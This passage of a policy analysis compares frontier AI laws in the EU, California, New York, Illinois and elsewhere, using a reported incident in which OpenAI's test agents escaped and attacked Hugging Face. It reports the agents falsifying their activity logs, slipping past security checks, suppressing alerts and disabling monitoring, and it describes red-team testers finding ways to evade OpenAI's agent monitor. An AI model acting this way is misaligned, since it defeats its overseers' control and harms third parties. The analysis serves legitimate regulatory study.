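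The AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show at least that the Commission could seek information beyond what the companies volunteered.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack had not reached the threshold for a report under SB 53. The law might have been expected to cover the attack more easily than the AI Act does, because it has no exemption for unreleased models, applies from the start of training and specifically addresses risks from internal use. The attack did not reach the threshold because of how the statute defines a critical safety incident.

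| Reportable event under SB 53 | Facts of the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm (the definition refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage) | No reported harm near that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but no reported injury |
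| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified parts of their own activity logs during a test of hacking; whether this showed enough additional risk is open to argument |

Snow was clearly right about the first three categories. The third is the most striking, because hundreds of agents escaped from a developer and attacked another company, which is a very clear loss of control. The July 2025 draft might have covered the incident, because financial damage was enough under that version and Hugging Face presumably spent money investigating and repairing its systems.

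The fourth category is harder to dismiss. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion appears not to cover it, although KQED reported that it does. Agents that falsify their logs and slip past security checks are arguably subverting their developer's monitoring. The remaining question is whether they did so in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could say that the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. A critic could answer that the legislature was worried about precisely this kind of threat, a group of agents that can hide its activity and break into another company.

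Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings, which included the falsified logs. Officials may therefore have ruled out a report without knowing the facts most relevant to the deception clause. Arnold and Llerena had warned of this difficulty. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered mandatory disclosure under the state laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) omitted the deception category from its client summary.

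The emergency office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report of every security breach connected with an AI developer. That is a fair description of the law, but the statement does not address the deception clause. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents or the German wiki either. Even if OpenAI had been required to file a report, the report would have gone to the emergency office, not to the public.

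Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that his vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its safeguard and audit requirements would probably have given the state more grounds to act, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in time. Governor Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", although only the legislature can change the law's definitions.

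Neither statute clearly covered the attack, for nearly opposite reasons. European law requires reports of quite modest harms but may not apply before a model reaches the market. California's law applies before release, but it mostly requires reports only after someone is hurt. A developer whose unreleased model breaks into a company without injuring anyone may not have to report it under either law.

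### California sues under older law

California did not need SB 53 to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

The complaint relies on two old bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law prohibits conduct that endangers or obstructs the public, and governments have long used it against harms such as pollution.

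Under the first, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about safety. The company had given assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold the models. According to the complaint, it knew that its models could behave deceptively and destructively, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped, and did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The state treats that account as evidence of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring.

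The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from a company's unsafe experiments. The complaint lists other alleged targets, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's press release says "at least 80". If the number is right, the Hugging Face attack was an unusually serious example of a fairly common event. The complaint's introduction does not define a loss of control, so the count could include agents that briefly reached a system they should not have and did no damage. Bonta says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about the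 full set of incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI has so far responded mostly by arguing that the suit is unfair. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General. The complaint about being singled out has some force, given the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, but it is a weak defence to a claim about what OpenAI told its own customers.

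### Whether the suit relies on SB 53

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Neither Boone's report nor Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, mentions a claim under SB 53. The state could still present a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful acts behind its first claim, without giving it a separate heading, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices.

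It is still surprising that the title page omits SB 53, since the allegations that OpenAI ignored its own policies and that it misled the public about safety resemble breaches of that law. The fines under SB 53 would also be larger, at up to $1 million per violation according to the law firm O'Melveny, compared with $2,500 for each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta has not explained the choice, but the definitions in SB 53 suggest a reason. SB 53's ban on misleading statements would require the state to show that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The duty to follow a framework would require the state to establish which document counts as the framework, and OpenAI has published a vaguer document for legal purposes. The older statute lets the state argue that a promise of secure testing was misleading without having to show that the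 test risked a catastrophe.

The smaller size of the fines may matter less than it seems, because the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control once against each of the two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. If it counted in the same way each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that Headwaters Wire cites from the complaint, the maximum would be $88 million, though even that would be a small sum for OpenAI.

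The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and to surrender profits from the conduct the state considers risky. OpenAI had already paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September, according to Headwaters Wire, and resumed on 1 October. It could end that pause whenever it liked, but it would not be free to drop safeguards that a judge had ordered.

### Federal subpoenas and other claims

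The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. It confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The inquiry began that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

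Attorneys general from both parties have shown interest in this approach. Bonta is a Democrat, and 15 attorneys general from Republican-led states had already told OpenAI to preserve its records and halt some high-risk tests, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They too suggested that OpenAI might have violated consumer law.

Private claims are also possible, and legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most to allege negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Each published incident makes similar harm easier to foresee, so developers should find it harder over time to argue that they could not have expected it. A company whose systems an agent broke into could also invoke laws against unauthorised computer access. Those laws are harder to apply where they require intent,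 because OpenAI told its models to hack but not to hack Hugging Face.

Consumer law has a similar problem. MLex (2026) reported that some observers doubted whether it suits internal tests of models that nobody can buy. The Californian complaint tries to avoid this. Its deception claim concerns what OpenAI told users of its existing products, and its nuisance claim does not require a consumer. A judge may still find the link between a customer's purchase and an internal experiment too weak, or decide that a risky software test is not a nuisance.

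If the deception claim succeeds, companies will learn that a voluntary safety promise can cost them money years after they made it. But only the part of the claim that depends on misleading statements makes such promises enforceable. Bonta would have had a weaker case against a developer that had said nothing about secure testing, though he could still have alleged a nuisance.

Enforcing older laws also depends on someone discovering the incident. Bonta could investigate because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and OpenAI admitted responsibility. His complaint draws on what OpenAI has since published, including its voluntary disclosure in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other companies have probably noticed this. Where no outsider has detected an incident and no statute clearly requires a report, the suit gives a developer one more reason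 to keep the incident private.

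## Which practices are now required, and where

By 2028, a developer that sells its models in Europe and the United States will be legally required to do most of what companies promised in Seoul, and a few things they did not promise. The clearest exception is the promise to stop when a model becomes too dangerous, which no government in this comparison has made a legal duty for developers.

In the table, "required" means that a statute or other binding rule makes the practice compulsory, even if the duty has not yet taken effect. "Promised" means that companies have committed to it, and "encouraged" means that governments have recommended it. "Absent" means that the scheme does not specifically address the practice, although a country's general law may.

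| Practice | Seoul | G7 | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Promised | Encouraged | Promised | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Encouraged | Absent |
| Duty to follow it | Promised | Encouraged | Promised | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Encouraged | Absent |
| Risk assessment before release | Promised | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Encouraged | Required |
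| Assessment of internal use | Absent | Absent | Promised | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Security of model weights | Promised | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Encouraged | Promised |
| Incident reports | Absent | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required | Required | Required | Encouraged | Absent |
| External evaluation | Encouraged | Encouraged | Promised | Absent | Absent | Required | Absent | Encouraged | Absent |
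| Whistleblower protection | Absent | Absent | Required | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Conditions for halting | Promised | Encouraged | Promised | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Encouraged | Absent |
| Approval before release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |

Some of these labels need explaining:

- In the EU column, "required" means that the AI Act or another EU law demands the practice. "Promised" means that only signatories of the Code of Practice have agreed to it.
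- New York's duties start in 2027, and those in Illinois in 2027 or 2028.
- South Korea's label for incident reports relies on a draft notice with a seven-day deadline, which the ministry may have changed.
- Japan's column repeats the G7's, because Japan started the Hiroshima process and its own statute adds only a duty to cooperate with government policy.
- China's two requirements apply to services offered to the public and mainly concern content. Its approval is formally a filing. The promise on security comes from 17 companies that agreed to protect their data and infrastructure in general.

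### From the Seoul promises to statute

In Seoul, companies promised five of the ten practices. California now requires four of these, and New York and Illinois will too: publishing a framework, following it, assessing risk before release and securing model weights. No jurisdiction in the table requires the fifth, setting conditions for halting. California also requires companies to assess internal use, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which were not among the five.

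Risk assessment before release is required in six of the nine columns and incident reporting in five. But New York and Illinois largely copied California, so counting the three states once is fairer. Publishing a framework is then required only in the United States, because the EU's signatories have to publish just summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce risk. Risk assessment and incident reporting are the only practices that more than two separate legal systems require.

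Assessment duties can differ considerably even when they share a label. The AI Act directly requires providers to evaluate their models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to complete a full assessment before a model goes on the market. The American state laws let a company choose its own method, so a very light assessment could comply.

New York's text leaves slightly less room for this than California's. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" each subject, while the amended RAISE Act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), requires one that describes "in detail" how the company "handles" it. New York's new office can also add reporting and publication requirements, for example on what a company learned after an incident. The act does not expressly give the office power to set safety tests.

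Illinois is the only jurisdiction in the table that requires an independent audit, and the audit examines the company more than the model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied and to assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have been given real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Signatories of the EU Code have promised outside testing of the model itself, but no jurisdiction in the table requires it. California and New York require companies only to disclose how far they involved outsiders.

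Whistleblower protection is one of the few practices for which Europe relies on older law. According to CSIS, the AI Act falls under the EU's general whistleblowing directive, which is already quite strict, and the Code adds only a few examples of good practice.

New York and Illinois come closer to requiring approval before release than the table shows. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. However, the statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and neither act lets officials reject it because a model is unsafe.

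### Two models and two developers

The compute estimate from the first section, C ≈ 6 × P × D, shows how these laws apply to particular models. Suppose that one model has 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, and another has 1 trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The first is nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but just below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The second is above both. The developer's annual revenue matters only in the American states, where the heavier duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million.

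- For the smaller model, any developer has the EU's upper-tier duties. None of the three state laws applies to the model, and neither does South Korea's safety article, even if the developer is one of the richest companies in the world.
- For the larger model, a developer with revenue above $500 million has the EU duties and all the duties in the three state columns. South Korea's also apply if the model uses state-of-the-art technology and could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or rights.
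- For the larger model, a developer with revenue below $500 million has the same EU duties, with simpler paperwork if it counts as a small company, and the same possible duties in South Korea. In the American states it has only the lighter duties, mainly a basic report at release and incident reports.

Japan's duty to cooperate would apply in every case, and China's filing rules would apply if the developer offered the model to the Chinese public. Neither country uses compute or revenue to decide whether its rules apply.

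All three state laws count the revenue of companies under common control, so a small laboratory owned by a large group is still subject to the heavier duties.

The smaller model is also closer to the American threshold than its estimate indicates, because the formula covers a single training run, while the state laws also count the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If that later training used more than another 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11% of the original run, the total would exceed 10²⁶ and the model would be a frontier model. It could also be over the threshold already if the estimate is too low. Unlike the European Commission, the states specify no margin for error.

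Many models have fallen between the two thresholds. Using Epoch AI's estimates for notable large models, CSIS counted about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP in May 2026 and three above 10²⁶ (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). This count includes fewer models than Epoch's list of 33 at or above the EU threshold. It also depends on outside estimates, because developers rarely publish their compute. Newer models may have changed the proportions.

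### The maximum fine for one breach

Suppose that a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion breaks one of its duties, for example by failing to report a serious incident. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even counting a euro as one dollar, the European maximum is 1,200 times as high. The European penalty equals about 11 days of the company's revenue, and California's equals about 13 minutes.

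California could get closer by suing over many violations at once, but to match the fine it would need 1,200 violations, each with the maximum penalty. New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for each violation after the first, so each would need 401. The Commission can impose a fine itself, while in all three states the attorney general has to win a civil action to get one of this size.

The difference between EU and US state fines is even larger for smaller developers. The EU caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million. California, New York and Illinois set no equivalent fine for a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million.

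These are maximum fines, and no regulator has yet imposed a fine near any of them on a frontier developer under these laws. A breach can also have other consequences. But the maximums differ enough that a company deciding which duty to neglect would have good reason to choose the Californian one.

### Why reporting became law and halting did not

Governments have most often required companies to assess their models and report what they find, and have least often limited what companies may build. Existing practice, cost, politics and evidence could each explain this pattern, though some fit the table better than others.

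California's legislators gave existing practice as one reason for SB 53. They wrote in the bill's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice. They wanted mandatory reporting because not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information. New York's legislators used almost the same sentence. On this account, the law mainly requires other developers to adopt the leading developers' existing practices.

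This explains the first two rows of the table well but not the row on halting. METR found that as many company frameworks promised to hold back a model until safeguards were ready as included capability thresholds, yet the states require a company to describe its thresholds and do not require it to hold back a model. Incident reporting also fits the explanation poorly, because CSIS found it in most of the legislation it compared but not necessarily in the Seoul commitments or in the transparency rules that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

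Cost explains more of the pattern. An incident report in California can be short, and Latham & Watkins advise that companies already prepared for California and New York will not need to spend significantly more to comply in Illinois for more than a year. Audits are harder to arrange. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 postponed them until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. Illinois has allowed about a year and a half, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Latham & Watkins expect few qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence.

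Halting could cost a developer far more than an audit would, because its competitors would continue. But cost does not explain why New York left out whistleblower protection, which CSIS calls cheap and highly effective.

Politics better explains that omission. CSIS found that American bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions as they advanced. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, but the final version does not. None of the newer bills CSIS examined includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. SB 53 met resistance even after legislators had weakened it. A later analysis by the California State Assembly records opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Three other business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, while Anthropic supported it.

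Illinois is the most useful case for separating these explanations. Its legislature passed mandatory audits only months after New York had settled on a law without them. Little new evidence that audits work had emerged in that time, and auditors were still in short supply. But OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, the Daily Herald reported, and it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. This suggests that a practice is much more likely to become law when the companies most affected accept it, though it does not prove that leading developers have a veto, since legislators may have had other reasons to vote for the bill.

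The EU did not write halting conditions into the AI Act either, so American lobbying cannot be the whole explanation for their absence. According to CSIS, member states' representatives were reluctant from the start to put duties on frontier developers. Even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered a mandatory power to shut models down.

Evidence that particular practices reduce harm has probably mattered least, since there was so little of it. This lack of evidence strengthens the case for disclosure, as supporters of SB 53 argue. It also makes it hard to write a rule for when to halt a model, because nobody can say with confidence which test result should trigger it. Yet uncertainty about how dangerous a model is could also be a reason to hold it back. When governments collect reports while letting releases continue, they are making a judgement about who should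 bear the risk in the meantime.

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that reports would not be enough, writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators repeated the point, but neither legislature imposed a general duty of care.

CSIS attributes the similarity between these laws to the same people and companies taking part in several of the processes that produced them, so the similarity does not show that legislators independently found the best practices. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU Code, and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the Code and the expert report that led to SB 53. CSIS also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. If so, the practices that California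 dropped in 2025 became harder to pass into law elsewhere, whatever their merits.

The lack of halting rules matters most when a developer finds that its own model is dangerous. CSIS considers Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have compelled the restriction and that another company might have released the model. The European Commission could now restrict such a model in the EU, but it would still have to learn of the danger and decide to act. A halting rule would put the duty to act on the developer that ran the test.

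## What comparisons across companies show about effect

Two indices have scored many of the same companies repeatedly since before the first legal duties applied. Neither shows a clear improvement since then, though both are coarse measures. Studies of a single scheme, such as the scoring of the White House pledges, have no earlier scores for comparison, so they can't show whether the scheme changed companies' behavior.

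### Stanford's transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. A company earns points for disclosing even unflattering information. In the first edition, in 2023, the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The eight developers that were scored again in 2024 all improved, by an average of 19 points, but AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

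*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies' mean transparency score had fallen from 58 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers added indicators, made several others stricter, and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time. It is possible to put a limit on the newcomers' effect. If all four had scored 14, the lowest score in the index, the other nine would have averaged

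(13 × 40 − 4 × 14) ÷ 9 ≈ 52

The newcomers could therefore account for at most about 12 of the 18 points, and they account for fewer because only two of them scored that low. Five companies from 2024 also dropped out. The stricter indicators explain some of the rest, but nobody can tell how much without rescoring the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules.

The index is also a poor measure of the effect of European law. The 2025 edition appeared in December, only four months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Apart from the summary of training data, those duties require little public disclosure, so a company could tell regulators much more than before without raising its score.

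IBM scored 81 points more than xAI in the index. The AI Act can't explain that gap, because any of these companies that sells models in Europe has the same basic duties. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little incentive to lead.

### The AI Safety Index

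The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct more broadly. For the July edition, the institute collected public documents on nine companies and surveyed them, with a cutoff of 3 June for evidence. Seven experts then graded each company in six domains, choosing their own weights for the 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic scored highest in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade in 2024 was a C, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In December 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+, according to a Los Angeles Times article carried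 by Magzter. OpenAI's 2026 score earned a C, but a C+ appears to start at 2.3. The 0.02 gap is too small to count as a decline, because the seven graders each use their own weights.

Companies lower in the table moved more. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible on "existential safety", which concerns preparation for AI that people might lose control of. All three failed that domain again in 2026.

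The panel also found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Over the same period, several companies expanded their published frameworks, which California had made compulsory. Pausing had not become a legal requirement. We would expect this difference if laws work, but also if companies simply do whatever is easiest for them.

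The safety frameworks allow a rough comparison of companies covered by a law or promise with those that are not. The table combines the institute's findings with METR's December 2025 list of frameworks.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Framework by December 2025 | Framework by June 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
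| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No full framework | F |
| Alibaba | No | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |

The first five companies are the only ones with full published frameworks, and they are probably the ones that California's SB 53 covers. All five had published a framework before Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, so the law did not create the gap, though it may have improved what the frameworks contain.

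Signing the Seoul promise explains only slightly better which companies published a framework. Five of the seven signatories published one, and neither of the two non-signatories did. If the five frameworks had been distributed at random among the nine companies, there would still have been a one in six chance that neither non-signatory had one. Nationality explains the pattern slightly better, since none of the three Chinese companies published a framework and five of the six others did. Anthropic, one of the five signatories with a framework, had published it before Seoul.

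Mistral ranked last even though it has signed the whole Code of Practice, which counts somewhat against the idea that European law changes how European companies behave. However, the Commission could not yet fine anyone when the institute stopped collecting evidence. If Mistral has a model in the upper tier, it may also have sent the AI Office a framework that the public can't see.

The grades have another problem as evidence about regulation. The institute says that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. If reviewers give a company credit for being regulated, its grade can't show whether regulation improved the company's conduct.

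### Whether a published risk report is sound

Both indices give companies credit for publishing documents about their safety. METR has gone further with Anthropic's risk reports, reviewing them five times since October 2025 to check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic spends more than 60 pages arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Its eight main claims provide several layers of reassurance. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and probably have no severe misalignment that its tests have missed. It adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave.

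In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

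METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic may not apply to later models. If a model is harmless mostly because it is not capable enough to do serious damage, a more capable model needs a new argument that relies more on claims about alignment and monitoring. METR found those claims less convincing than the claim about capability. Its review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

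An earlier review shows how a report can reach the right answer without establishing it. In February Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey about using the models. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

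METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of that report, so outside review can at least improve a document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. The review may have influenced that decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

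None of these faults would clearly violate SB 53. California requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results, but not to show that the evidence supports them. Anthropic also disclosed things that it apparently could have withheld, including, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, an instance of unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Unusual candour will raise a company's score on an index that counts disclosures, even if the company fails to prove its case.

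### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and says its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

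OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) says that each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The right to redact may matter more than the lack of a veto. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let them share their highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, but the redactions leave readers having to trust METR. METR had the right to disclose that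 Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also questions METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

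METR has criticised Anthropic's reports in public, which is some evidence of its independence, and it recently raised about $71 million in commitments, which should help with staffing. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can apparently dismiss METR, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

No law required either company to admit these evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice calls for external testing but not for embedded evaluators, and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. Anthropic cited its own September promise and the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The arrangement is therefore evidence that voluntary commitments can still lead to new practices. But both companies agreed to it after the summer's agent incidents, while investigations were under way and stricter bills were being prepared,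 so fear of legislation may have contributed.

At OpenAI, outside testing coincided with a change in monitoring. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). The cause of the change is uncertain, because the testers examined the system as it stood on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and such an incident would lead most companies to review their monitoring.

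### Why cause is hard to establish

Nearly every claim about the effect of these schemes is hard to test because there is no good comparison group. The AI Act covers all providers that sell models in Europe, so no similar group is outside the law. California's law leaves out some developers, but they are smaller or train smaller models, so they would probably behave differently even without the law.

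Companies also prepare for laws in advance. Anthropic published its SB 53 document 13 days before the law took effect, so a study comparing conduct before and after 1 January would count the document as voluntary. Using the date of signature would help, but California's legislators had been debating frontier AI rules since 2024, so companies may have started preparing before the law was signed.

Companies also influence the law. SB 53 drew on existing practice, and leading companies helped to shape it. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei lists Anthropic's role in passing the law among its costly contributions to safety and says the company argued for a stronger version. If companies with good practices support laws that require those practices, we can learn little from their compliance about what the laws changed.

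Most of the data come from the companies, which choose what to publish and how to answer surveys. Incident counts can also be misleading, because a new reporting duty should increase the number of reported incidents even if it reduces the number that occur.

Finally, the most serious harms are too rare for researchers to measure a law's effect by counting them. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and a law cuts it to 1%, which would be an enormous success. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% (0.98¹⁰) to about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law worked. Researchers have to rely on more frequent events, such as escapes from test environments, and hope that whatever prevents those also prevents catastrophes.

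### Comparisons that could do better

Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of a frontier AI law on company conduct. The Stanford researchers came closest, but they looked at the effect of their own index, not of a law. They took the rise in companies' scores between 2023 and 2024 as a sign that scoring companies, together with other pressures, makes them disclose more. They had no unscored companies for comparison, and the fall in scores in 2025 makes the claim harder to support.

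Their index could still support a better test. A researcher could divide the indicators into those that a law now covers, such as training data, and those that no law covers. Suppose that companies disclosed 30% of the items in each group before the law, and afterwards disclosed 60% of the covered items and 40% of the others. The estimated effect would be

(60 − 30) − (40 − 30) = 20 percentage points

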